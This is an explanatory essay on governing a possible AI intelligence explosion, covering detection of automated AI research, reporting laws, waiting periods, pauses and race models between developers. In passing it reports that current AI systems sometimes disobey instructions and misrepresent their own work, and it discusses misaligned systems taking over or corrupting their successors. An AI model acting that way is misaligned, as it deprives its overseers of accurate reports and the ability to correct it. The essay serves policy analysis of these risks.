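Perhaps most of this preparation is unnecessary. If superintelligence turns out to be misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its makers didn't intend, it will take over and plans for space law will have been wasted. If it is aligned, people can ask it to solve the remaining problems far better than anyone could today. On this view, alignment is the only thing worth working on now.

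MacAskill and Moorhouse agree with part of this. If AI is about to transform drug discovery, paying people to search for new drugs by hand has limited value. They also see little point in preparing now for technologies that will probably arrive late, such as advanced nanotechnology.

Views differ on problems that arise before AI can help solve them. A small group could use AI systems of intermediate ability to take over a country or an AI company. If superintelligence came later, that group would control it, and nobody else could use it to restore the balance of power. AI could also damage public debate before it became capable enough to help repair the damage.

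Some opportunities to set rules also close early. Countries are already setting norms on autonomous weapons, and those norms could affect how many drones they build later. The main treaty on outer space dates from 1967 and has barely changed, so whatever governments agree in the next few years could still apply during an explosion. Voters choose leaders for years at a time, so the people in office when an explosion begins would probably still be in office when it ends. New treaties can take years to negotiate, and very capable advisers would not necessarily shorten the talks.

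One opportunity, a deal to share power, depends on nobody knowing who will win. A country with a 20 percent chance of ending up with all the world's power, and an 80 percent chance of ending up with none, should prefer a guaranteed 20 percent share, because the first fifth would secure its survival and prosperity and the rest would add less. Its rivals can reason the same way, so a deal is possible. Once one country has won, sharing would mean giving up power it already holds and getting nothing in return. Even a deal made before then would achieve little unless the eventual winner could be made to keep it.

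Finally, leaders would have to use the help that AI systems offer. Procurement and privacy rules might keep officials from using the best systems, or officials might not trust those systems. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that politicians can already consult impartial experts, yet often choose advisers for their loyalty.

Leaving problems to later AI makes sense when they arrive late, and governments could deliberately postpone some others. For example, an agreement not to send probes beyond the Solar System would delay deciding who may settle other stars until people had better advice. This approach fails most clearly for the distribution of power, because a mistake there could leave the wrong people in charge of the system meant to correct it.

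### People and experiments as brakes

Other critics doubt that technology would outpace institutions so easily. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit AI's effects more than the capabilities will. For example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, while clinical trials still take years because of regulation and safety risks. Kapoor and colleagues criticise both people who assume that superintelligence would remove such obstacles and people who want to preserve every one of them unchanged.

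Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made an earlier version of the argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They held that in safety-critical fields, adoption lags decades behind invention. One of their examples was a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the developer's tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. After experiences like that, hospitals have good reason to adopt the next tool slowly.

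This argument is strong where someone has to approve a technology before it can have an effect, and the compressed century would look much milder in hospitals, schools and courts. It is much weaker where nobody has to approve anything. A criminal can use AI to break into a hospital's computers whether or not the hospital has adopted AI. A frontier developer can put a new system to work on AI research on the day it is ready, often before anyone outside the company knows it exists. Slow institutions would therefore hold back many of the benefits but fewer of the dangers. Kapoor and colleagues want institutions to reform and societies to become more resilient, so that societies can absorb harm they fail to prevent. They accept that slowing change can provide valuable time.

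Experiments set a limit of their own. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, argues that even a superintelligent system would have to wait for the physical world to answer its questions. In Luuk's model, a researcher faces a pool of ideas, of which a fraction r would work. With probability β (beta), the researcher picks the best idea available, and otherwise picks one at random. The chance that the next test succeeds is

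π = β + (1 − β) · r

Here β stands for intelligence and is unrelated to the β in the growth equation for AI progress. If a tenth of the ideas would work, an ordinary researcher with a β of 0.1 succeeds 19 percent of the time, and a superintelligent one with a β of 0.9 succeeds 91 percent of the time. Since each test takes equally long for both, the superintelligent researcher is 4.8 times as fast. Its advantage grows as good ideas become rarer, but can never exceed 0.9 divided by 0.1, or nine times. Luuk simulated a digital setting and a physical one in which each test took 100 times as long. Even with perfect choice of ideas, finishing took about 95 times as long in the physical setting.

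Both results depend heavily on the assumptions. The ceiling of nine comes from setting the ordinary researcher's β at 0.1, and a value of 0.01 would raise it to 90. The model also allows only one test at a time, whereas a thousand laboratories could run a thousand at once, and a cleverer researcher might design one experiment that settles several questions. Still, nobody can shorten certain delays, such as the two years it takes to test directly whether a drug is safe to take for that long.

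Luuk treats purely digital work as the exception because a computer can run the tests at its own speed. Governments would therefore probably face digital problems, such as hacking, mass persuasion and runaway AI research, before weapons that depend on new physical science. They would have some time to prepare for the weapons but very little for the digital problems.

The simulations also suggest that compulsory delays slow the most capable systems most. When Luuk added ten authorisation steps to the digital setting, the superintelligent agent's advantage over the ordinary one fell from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. The superintelligent agent wastes less time on bad ideas, so it spends a larger share of its time waiting for permission. Luuk recommends requiring physical keys and approval by several people for the most dangerous actions. A government that wants to move faster should be careful about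 which of its own delays it removes.

### Faster government

Giving staff better tools is the obvious way to speed up a government. In 2025, British and American civil servants working on sensitive matters could not easily use the best publicly available AI models. MacAskill and Moorhouse want agencies to relax the rules that restrict access, sign confidentiality agreements with AI companies and start training staff before they need the skills. They also propose AI systems that check claims, forecast events and tutor politicians.

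How much time this would save depends on how long each step takes. Suppose a new safety rule takes 20 months. Officials spend eight months studying evidence, drafting the rule and reading comments. The public has four months to comment, departments take four months to settle their disagreements, and the legislature takes four months to approve the rule. If AI cut the officials' eight months to less than one, the rule would still take almost 13 months. Saving much more would mean hearing fewer people or giving them less time to respond.

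In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, from May 2026, the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi reject the idea that AI promises a truly "post-human bureaucracy". They regard large language models, like markets and bureaucracies, as a means of reorganising relations between people. Their view fits the example of the safety rule well. An AI system could summarise ten thousand objections in minutes, but ministers would still have to decide whose objections should prevail, and answer for the decision.

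Fast advice can also be bad advice. Chan and colleagues note that current AI systems sometimes disobey instructions and misrepresent their own work. Officials who rely on such a system because they are short of time will also have little time to check it. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry about AI advisers that confirm what a politician already believes, and would prefer ones that challenge those beliefs. AI tools are likely to help most with work that people can check quickly, such as finding a contradiction between two regulations.

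Preparing measures in advance could save far more time than drafting them faster. Because progress during an intelligence explosion would outpace normal policymaking, Chan and colleagues want governments to have measures ready and activate them as evidence emerges. They suggest emergency plans for severe labour market disruption, geopolitical instability and loss of control over AI systems. MacAskill and Moorhouse propose agreeing in advance on a trigger point, such as AI having automated half the work of machine learning researchers. Without one, people might never agree that the explosion had begun, because each step would look modest. If the legislature in the example had already debated and approved the safety rule, officials would only have to confirm that the trigger had been reached, and the process could take a week or two instead of 13 months.

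Prepared powers have drawbacks, however. Someone has to determine whether the trigger has been met, and the companies hold most of the necessary data. A plan can cover only what people foresee, and one written in 1925 would not have included nuclear fission, which scientists discovered in 1938. Governments can also abuse such powers. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly drafted one could let a government slow down every company except a favourite. The usual safeguard is an expiry date, but faster progress would weaken it. At ten times today's pace, a 30-day emergency power would cover 300 days' worth of progress, long enough for the favoured company to build a lead its rivals might never close.

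Forethought lists a more ambitious idea, a constitutional convention that the world would call once AI reached a set level of capability. About a thousand people, representing nations in proportion to population, would spend a year on the first round. If AI progressed ten times as fast as it does today, a decade's worth of progress would happen in that year. Forethought also lists a speed limit that would keep technology and the economy from growing more than five times as fast as in 2023. Even then, delegates would see up to five years' worth of change during the first round, so the convention would need a way to slow AI development while it met.

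## Detecting an explosion and slowing it

A law that takes effect when AI does a set share of AI research works only if someone outside the companies can tell when AI reaches that share, and someone then has the means to slow the research down.

### Why the first stages would be hidden

AI companies usually use a new system internally before they sell it. This internal deployment can last for months. OpenAI, for example, spent six months on safety research and adjustments before it released GPT-4 in 2023. One of the first things a company uses such a system for is AI research, so, as Chan and colleagues point out, the company could automate much of that research without anyone outside noticing.

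As progress speeds up, a fixed release delay hides a larger gap between a company's best software and what is on sale. If a company always releases its software six months after finishing it, and progress follows the path that Chan and colleagues estimate for the period after full automation, then six months into that period its best software would be less than three times as efficient as anything on sale. After seventeen months, it would be about forty times as efficient.

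Companies might also stop selling their best research systems. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, asked 25 researchers about this in August and September 2025. They invited 182 people, found through literature searches, conference workshops and personal recommendations. Seven of the 25 worked at frontier developers, four used to, nine were academics, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Field alone sorted the answers into themes, and the AI model Claude classified the transcripts for the charts. The sample is small and not random, and people who already worried about the subject may have been more likely to accept. Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

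Of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear answer about deployment, ten expected companies to keep systems that can do AI research to themselves, four expected a public release, and six thought it would depend on the company or the government. The most common reason for secrecy was that a released system would also speed up competitors. Ten interviewees mentioned scarce chips, which a company can use either to serve customers or to do research. One guessed that $100,000 of computing might do research worth $1 million in salaries. But companies also have to show investors growing revenue, which is a reason to release the systems.

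A company could satisfy both pressures by selling a smaller model trained to imitate its best one. The public would then see steady improvement without knowing how far ahead the best model was.

### What to measure

Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to submit standard reports on AI research. The most obvious figure to include is the share of research that AI does, but it becomes less informative as it rises. If AI's part takes almost no time and people do the rest at their present speed, a share of 80 percent makes research 5 times as fast, 98 percent makes it 50 times as fast, and 99 percent makes it 100 times as fast. An error of one percentage point near the top could therefore hide a doubling of research speed. Companies also have to decide what counts as work done by AI, since a person may have chosen the problem, rejected three bad attempts and approved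 the fourth.

The pace of efficiency gains is closer to what matters, but an observer needs several doublings to see that the doubling time is shrinking. On the estimates above, the first three doublings would take about 4.5, 3.4 and 2.6 months. Someone who waited for all three would have used up ten and a half of the seventeen months before progress became ten times as fast. Someone who acted after two would have only one comparison, 4.5 months against 3.4, and ordinary measurement error could produce a gap that size. Even with Anthropic's internal data, METR could give only a wide range for the speed-up. Efficiency figures can also miss new abilities, and would barely change if a system did old tasks no more efficiently but could suddenly plan a year of research.

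Spending records would help show whether a shortage of experiments will hold AI research back. A company divides its research budget between people, chips for experiments and chips that run AI researchers. If it doubled its spending on the chips that run AI researchers and progress hardly changed, experiments would be the likely bottleneck. But the records would not show if a company made its AI researchers twice as good on the same chips, because they track only what it spends.

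The people Field and colleagues interviewed suggested other signs, such as how long a task a system can finish alone, whether it can write 10,000 lines of correct code in one go, or whether it can train a small model unaided. A forecasting researcher thought a growing number of advanced systems reserved for internal use would be a warning. That is a sensible sign to watch for, but only insiders would see it.

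The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objects that there is no agreed method for evaluating recursive self-improvement, and that a proposed federal framework would leave the government to develop one later with the companies it is measuring. As a precedent, the institute cites a law on reporting cyber incidents that Congress passed in 2022. Four years later, officials still had no settled definition of the incidents that companies must report.

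Rough figures would still be better than none, because a change in a crude measure can be informative even if its level is not. ARI (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes confidential quarterly reports to the federal government. These would be frequent enough at first, but once progress was ten times as fast as today, each report would cover between three and four doublings, and monthly or weekly figures would make more sense.

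People inside an AI company could notice things that reporting forms don't cover. Chan and colleagues suggest placing independent auditors in AI companies, much as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at power stations. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to something similar in September 2026. Two months later, his follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators who have employee-like access. Such evaluators are probably the best available source of early warning, provided they may tell a government what they see. Evaluators who need the company's permission to stay may hesitate to raise an alarm for fear of losing their access.

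### What companies must report today

Four sets of rules in the United States bear on the problem.

| Rule | Timing | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Published safety frameworks and incident reports within 72 hours, for large developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
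| Illinois's SB 315 | From 2027, with audits from 2028 | Duties similar to those in the other two states, plus an independent audit every year |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for all AI) | Signed in September 2026 | Voluntary: internal safety teams and outside auditors by 31 December 2026, minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 |

The law firm Morrison Foerster says the Illinois law is the first in any state to require such audits. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies had accepted the Accord's year-end deadline: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX.

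None of these measures was designed to detect an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues find that existing reporting rules, including those of California and New York, either cover internal AI research poorly or do not specify which indicators a company must report. A company that tripled the speed of its research without an accident would also have no incident to report. Progress could become ten times as fast in seventeen months, and an annual audit might take place only once in that time. The Accord's auditors could examine research automation if the coming standards required it, but the commitments are voluntary.

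Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes adding independent evaluation and regular reports on a developer's overall risks to what California and New York already require. A new California bill, SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would require more specific information. State senator Josh Becker introduced it on 7 December 2026. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the largest developers would have to publish their models' capabilities, how they divide their computing power, and staff surveys on how much AI speeds up their work. These are close to the indicators above, but no independent party would have to check the reports until October 2028.

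State rules may also face federal opposition. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, notes that the federal government has actively opposed states' attempts to regulate frontier AI because it fears too much regulation would hold the industry back.

### Conditions for continued development

Ord gives several reasons to restrict recursive self-improvement itself as well as its products. A faster loop speeds up the work that creates risks more than it speeds up the safety research and public debate that reduce them. Bigger jumps between models give people fewer chances to learn from the failures of moderately capable ones. And a single misaligned system that helped build its successor could corrupt every system after it.

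In summer 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter asking the US government to support work on ways to pace automated AI development. The policy writer Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knows what pacing means in practice, and that supporters and opponents therefore argue about different things. The main options for pacing differ a good deal in how much judgement they require.

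Setting conditions for continued development is the most demanding option. A company could keep automating its research only while it met safety requirements, such as close monitoring of the AI systems doing the research, and a regulator would stop it if the evidence fell short. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) propose that independent assessors would ideally estimate each company's existential risk, the chance that its work leads to human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Their example limit of 1 percent a month is only an illustration, but it is startlingly lenient. A company that used its full allowance for a year would impose a risk of about 11 percent, and three such companies would together impose about 30 percent.

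Nobody can measure such a risk to within one percentage point. Two honest assessors' estimates could differ tenfold, and a company would prefer to hire the more lenient assessor. Lifland and colleagues still like this approach best in principle, because it would reward a company for choosing safer methods. They concede that it needs long preparation and that a malicious or incompetent government could misuse it.

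Twelve AI companies had published safety policies by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). These policies typically require stronger safeguards when a model reaches a capability threshold, such as the ability to automate AI research. Each company sets its own thresholds, runs the tests, decides how to respond to the results, and can change the policy.

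Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026. It argued that stopping alone while less careful rivals carried on would not make the world safer. Amodei calls pauses in general "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because the benefits are so large. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

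In November, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety cited the February decision among its reasons for calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people signed it within a week, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Anthropic's reasoning is the same as Alder's in the testing example, and it is right that a company pausing alone doesn't stop its rivals. But a promise to pause matters most when pausing would put the company at a disadvantage to its competitors. If the promise lapses then, neither the public nor a rival considering its own pause can rely on it.

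Some also doubt Anthropic's later warnings. The company called for an option to pause in June 2026, days after it filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, Scientific American reports. Sceptics saw the call as a business strategy. The timing gives them some grounds for suspicion, but it doesn't affect whether a pause would work.

### Speed limits

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued in September that companies must slow how fast they improve their models so that work on preventing harm can keep up. At the end of November he announced that, as a first step, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time. Amodei proposes that a law set the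 wait at 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post that draws on a Reuters report. In August, Lifland and colleagues had suggested about nine months.

A waiting period slows the feedback loop by lengthening the time between one model and the next. If training takes three months and each model helps to build the next as soon as the rules allow, each generation takes three months plus the waiting period.

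| Waiting period | Length of one generation | Generations in 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 months | 6 |
| 14 days | about 3 and a half months | about 5 |
| 60 to 90 days | 5 to 6 months | 3 to 4 |
| 9 months | 12 months | 1 or 2 |

The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Anthropic's models would take self-improvement to a critical level. A 14-day wait for each generation would add up to 84 days. The real slowdown would be smaller, because research would continue on older models during each wait. On these figures, the waits would achieve very little. Häggström had already compared AI development to driving in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, where a sensible driver would stop the car.

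A short wait would have a larger effect if the loop became very fast. If companies learned to produce an improved model every two weeks, a 14-day wait would double the length of each generation. A legal minimum of any length would also rule out growth that approaches infinity by a finite date, because generations could not keep getting shorter.

Anthropic has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that the company moved over 100 staff to safety work. The delay is a bigger sacrifice for the company than the 14-day wait, but it happens only once.

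A major advantage of a waiting period is that no official has to judge how dangerous a model is. The wait starts automatically when training ends, and regulators can check compliance from that date and a record of what the model did afterwards. SB 27 would require a waiting period in California from April 2027 and cap the share of computing power that the largest developers may use for AI research. The bill does not yet specify the length of the wait or the level of the cap. During the wait, a company could still sell the model, test it and use it for safety work.

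Lifland and colleagues, who support the bill and advised one of its co-sponsors, point out a serious gap. The limits apply only to models trained with more than 10^25 calculations. Better algorithms may already make a new model just below that threshold more useful than a large one several months old, so a company could do its research with small models without waiting. A start-up could also do the research with a frontier developer's newest model, and the results might then reach the developer.

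Governments could also limit how companies use their chips. Lifland and colleagues suggest, for example, that a company use at least 70 percent of its computing power to serve customers and 25 percent for safety research, leaving 5 percent for everything else, including training better models. To avoid arguments over what counts as safety research, the company would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the 25 percent, which would discourage it from hiding valuable discoveries there. Outside auditors could check both shares, but they would need extensive access to each company. Each doubling of software efficiency would also double what the company could do with its 5 percent, so the government would have to keep tightening the rule.

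The most literal speed limit would cap how much a model's measured abilities could rise each month. Its main weakness is that a regulator would apply it using test scores. A company learns how capable a model is only after training it, and by then the only way to comply may be to leave the model unused. The company would also have a reason to prefer tests on which its models score poorly.

### A pause at the threshold

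A pause has a clearer effect than a speed limit, but someone has to decide when to start it. Forethought has sketched a plan for a one-month pause. Governments would agree in advance on signs that an explosion was beginning, such as AI test scores, investment and economic growth. A panel of experts would use these as guidelines and decide when the threshold had been crossed. The United States would then stop frontier development and hold a convention on the rules for what follows. Other countries that verifiably paused could send delegates.

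Forethought argues that a month's pause would be most useful at that point. Political leaders would have clearer evidence than they have now, and better AI systems could help them think it through. A formal declaration would also turn a gradual process that is easy to ignore into a distinct event. Every company would stop at the same time, so none would fall behind the others, and a country more than a month ahead would still lead. If a month proved too short, the convention could extend the pause.

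The pause would be easy to enforce, at least within one country. Lifland and colleagues suggest ordering companies to use all their computing power to serve customers, which would leave none for training.

Choosing the threshold is much harder. It has to be crossed early enough that no AI system is yet dangerous and no country is far ahead, but late enough that most leaders believe the warning. False alarms are likely. Suppose an explosion has a one in ten chance of starting in any year, and the panel would recognise nine out of ten real ones but also raise a false alarm in one out of ten ordinary years. Half of all alarms would then be false. In a comment under Forethought's proposal, a reader raises the danger of false alarms and adds that people waiting for an explosion might neglect harms that build up gradually.

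A good reason to keep the first pause short is that a false alarm would be tolerable if the pause lasted a month but ruinous if it lasted ten years. A short pause would let the panel act on weaker evidence, though not often, because companies and voters would resist a third pause after two false alarms.

The benefits lost during a pause can be weighed in a similar way. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, a month's delay would lead to around 500,000 more deaths. With 8 billion people alive, the pause would save more lives than it lost if it cut the chance of human extinction by more than about one in 16,000. That is a small reduction, but an idle month would not achieve it. Leicht thinks that halting progress and resuming it later from a worse position would be a blunder. A month would be too short to negotiate treaties from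 scratch, so drafts would have to be ready before the pause starts. Forethought expects the prospect of a convention to encourage people to write them.

Forethought admits that the plan would also come too late for an explosion that took days or weeks, and that a country less than a month ahead would have little reason to agree to it. A simpler alternative is to pass the substantive rules now. Forethought replies that later rules would rest on better knowledge. That is a reasonable argument for waiting on space law or the rights of digital minds, but a weaker one for waiting on reporting duties, which governments need before they can tell that the threshold is near.

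### Bans and red lines

Some people would forbid certain kinds of self-improvement. In 2024, an international group of scientists proposed in Beijing that no AI system should improve itself or other systems without explicit human approval and assistance. In September 2026, Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, urged countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately, until research has made it safe. Two weeks later, after several heads of state had jointly called for control of frontier models, Brakel (2026) repeated Türk's call in *We must pressure AI companies*, a statement for the Future of Life Institute. Brakel wants binding independent oversight and warns governments against shielding companies from liability in return for inspections.

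Companies could comply with a ban on improvement without human approval while changing little. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) observes that the criteria for meaningful approval remain unclear. If AI systems doing research propose 500 changes a day, a person working eight hours has less than a minute for each, and could approve them all while understanding hardly any. The paper therefore recommends, among other things, that companies thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their systems, even when AI does the work.

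The researchers Field and colleagues interviewed disagreed about red lines, which are limits that should trigger a strong response from companies or governments if crossed. Even supporters saw difficulties. A precise threshold, such as a score on a particular test, may have little to do with the danger, while a broad one, such as "autonomous self-improvement", is hard to measure. Any AI project involves some automatic improvement, even if it is only software that makes other software run faster. One researcher at a frontier developer expected verification to be "a nightmare", and others thought enforcement might require unjustifiable surveillance.

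They also worried that a limit set too early could block useful work and that one set too late would be worthless. One participant thought AI might pass any threshold chosen today without much happening. Five participants clearly preferred transparency to fixed limits, often without being asked, and the paper reports that almost all favoured some transparency measure. The interviews took place about a year before Anthropic published its latest automation figures, so some participants may have changed their minds.

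Transparency would let a government work out which limit to set and check whether companies were keeping to it. It would not slow an explosion by itself, so it makes more sense as a first step towards a limit than as a replacement for one.

### Emergency powers and favoured companies

The SAFE AI Act, which two Democrats and a Republican released in outline on 19 November, would combine several of these measures in federal law. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, the act would require safety frameworks and incident reports, punish violations with civil penalties, and let the government stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. States could adopt stricter rules. Hashim, Irwin and Ford add that the act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers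 liable for unintended harm their models do to third parties, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

This would cover both detection and slowing, which no current American law does. The emergency power might still come too late for an explosion. A court could easily decide that the danger from a model speeding up research inside a company was not immediate, because the model may have harmed nobody yet and the danger lies in what its successors might do. The power to limit growth suits the problem better.

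A draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers, and that *Politico* published in October, sets a more demanding test. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), the government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bill might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. An Anthropic spokesperson said the bill contained "sensible policies".

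Those who want a high bar can argue that officials might show favouritism by sparing a company run by their allies or one that works for the army. This risk depends heavily on the kind of brake. Officials who apply a risk threshold can find one company's evidence convincing and another's inadequate, and outsiders would struggle to prove bias. A fixed waiting period gives officials much less discretion. One former employee of a frontier developer told Field and colleagues that a red line is "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy".

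Even simple rules can favour some companies. A cap on the share of computing power spent on research leaves the company with the most chips furthest ahead, and an exemption for national security could cover whichever developer the government had hired. SB 27 would also let a state emergency office limit the rate of progress in other ways from July 2027, restoring some of the discretion that its fixed rules avoid. In the newsletter analysis *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports the bill but would have rejected one like it a year earlier, for fear that officials would apply it badly or too aggressively. Publishing every exemption with its reasons and letting rival companies challenge it in court would make favouritism harder to hide, although a court might take months to rule.

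## Races between developers and between states

A government that slowed its own AI companies would not slow their foreign rivals, just as a company that slows down alone does not slow its competitors. Alder and Birch faced a simple form of this problem, in which each could only test its system or skip the tests. Real developers choose how careful to be, and their choice depends on how close the nearest rival is.

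### How a close rival lowers safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this decision, and later researchers have often extended the model. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI system. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

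Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, the leader is ahead by D = 0.2, and enmity is 0.5. If both took full precautions, the leader would win without risk, for a payoff of 1, and the laggard would get 0.5. But the laggard could cut its safety to just under 0.8, win the race and expect a payoff of almost 0.8. The leader therefore has to cut its own safety to stay ahead, and the laggard can respond by cutting further.

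The cutting stops when the laggard no longer gains by overtaking. If the leader's safety is s, the laggard expects s(1 − e) from letting the leader win and at most s − D from overtaking. Overtaking pays if

s − D > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e

The leader keeps its safety at D/e, up to a maximum of 1. In the example that is 0.2/0.5, or 0.4, and the laggard expects 0.2 whether or not it overtakes. The leader wins, but with a 60 percent chance of disaster. With full precautions, the leader's expected payoff would have been 1 instead of 0.4, and the laggard's 0.5 instead of 0.2, so both would have gained from an enforceable promise to take them.

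Under the formula, a larger lead or less enmity would also increase safety. A lead of 0.5 would let the leader take full precautions at the same level of enmity, and halving the enmity to 0.25 would raise safety from 0.4 to 0.8 with the same lead.

### What rivals know and how many there are

The size of the lead varies from race to race, so Armstrong and colleagues also average over all the capabilities the teams might have, from 0 to a maximum µ (mu). A high µ means skill matters much more than cutting corners. With µ at 4 and enmity at 1, their formulas give the following chances of disaster.

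| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including their own | 0 percent | 20 percent |
| Only their own capability | 8 percent | 33 percent |
| Every team's capability | 23 percent | 45 percent |

More information makes the race more dangerous in this model. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, so the winner is reckless only when all the teams are weak. If capabilities are public, even a very strong leader takes risks whenever another team is close behind, which happens more often than all the teams being weak. But when enmity is low and cutting corners matters a lot to winning, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge, because the teams would have taken large risks anyway and some of them now learn that they don't need to.

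The number of teams matters because a team's cuts to safety can cause a disaster only if that team wins. In the top row of the table, cutting safety by four percentage points raises a team's chance of winning by about one point, however many teams there are. The cut also adds four points of disaster risk if the team wins, which happens half the time with two teams and a fifth of the time with five. On average, it therefore adds two points of risk with two teams, which outweighs the one-point gain in the chance of winning, but only 0.8 of a point with five. Extra teams can occasionally make the race slightly safer if skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, because the best of many teams is unlikely to be weak.

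*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. In the paper's model, when the market exceeds a critical size, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most mental work) even though the expected value of reaching it is negative for them.

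### Why openness can also make a race safer

The 2013 model leaves out much of what happens in a real race. It assumes that the team with the highest score always wins and that everyone knows exactly how much risk each shortcut adds. Teams cannot make agreements, and they choose their safety level only once, so none can slow down, see whether its rivals do the same, and respond. Relaxing some of these assumptions reverses the finding about information.

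Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. In their version, the chance that team i beats team j is

e^(m·k_i) / (e^(m·k_i) + e^(m·k_j))

Here k is a team's score, e is the mathematical constant 2.718 rather than enmity, and m is a parameter called decisiveness. If m is 0, each team is equally likely to win. As m rises, the team with the higher score becomes more certain to win, until the result matches the 2013 model. When m is 6, a team that is 0.2 ahead wins about 77 percent of the time.

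When luck matters, cutting corners gains a team less, so even close rivals stay fairly careful. Teams that learn they are far apart take fewer risks, and this benefit can outweigh the danger from teams that learn they are close. In one worked example with high enmity between teams, public information is safer whenever m is below about 6. Nobody knows how decisive a race to superintelligence would be, but an intelligence explosion would probably make it more decisive, because a developer that reached the feedback loop slightly earlier could pull away from the rest.

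Repeated decisions change the result more. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause at speed 0 to a race at speed 1, and can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, less than 1. Whenever the leading firm's AI is ahead of that knowledge, a disaster can permanently end both firms' profits. Each firm cares only about its own profit, which grows at a rate α for each unit of its own capability and falls at a rate β for each unit of its rival's, where α is larger than β.

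Both firms could limit themselves to speed g, which carries no risk. Whether they do depends on the risk of racing per unit of time.

- If the risk is below (1 − g)(α − β), the extra profit growth from racing outweighs it, and the firms race.
- If the risk is above (1 − g)α, a firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival keeps racing, and pacing can last.
- Between these values, each firm is willing to pace if the other does and prefers to race if the other races.

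With g at 0.5, α at 2 and β at 1, the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1. A higher risk makes restraint easier because each firm would lose its own profits in a disaster. Selfish firms could hold back without a government forcing them to, provided they agreed that the risk was high.

In the middle range, the threat that a rival would start racing in response keeps a firm from cheating. Secrecy weakens that threat. Suppose a firm can hide its progress for six months, and safe development runs at half of full speed. A firm that races in secret gains a lead equal to three months of full-speed progress before its rival reacts, and keeps that lead afterwards. The longer a firm can hide its progress, the more tempting cheating becomes. Fudenberg and Koh therefore think firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example through embedded evaluators. That would give firms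 a selfish reason to accept the kind of inspection that governments might otherwise have to impose.

The model makes some optimistic assumptions. It has only two firms, both know the size of the risk, and safety knowledge advances at the same speed whatever they spend on it. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by the same economists, reaches bleaker results. In its model, stopping is permanent, and each firm is unsure whether its rival is rational. If the firms have little confidence in each other's rationality, they race until disaster strikes in every equilibrium (every outcome in which neither firm could gain by changing its own strategy). If they have somewhat more confidence, they might race to disaster or stop immediately.

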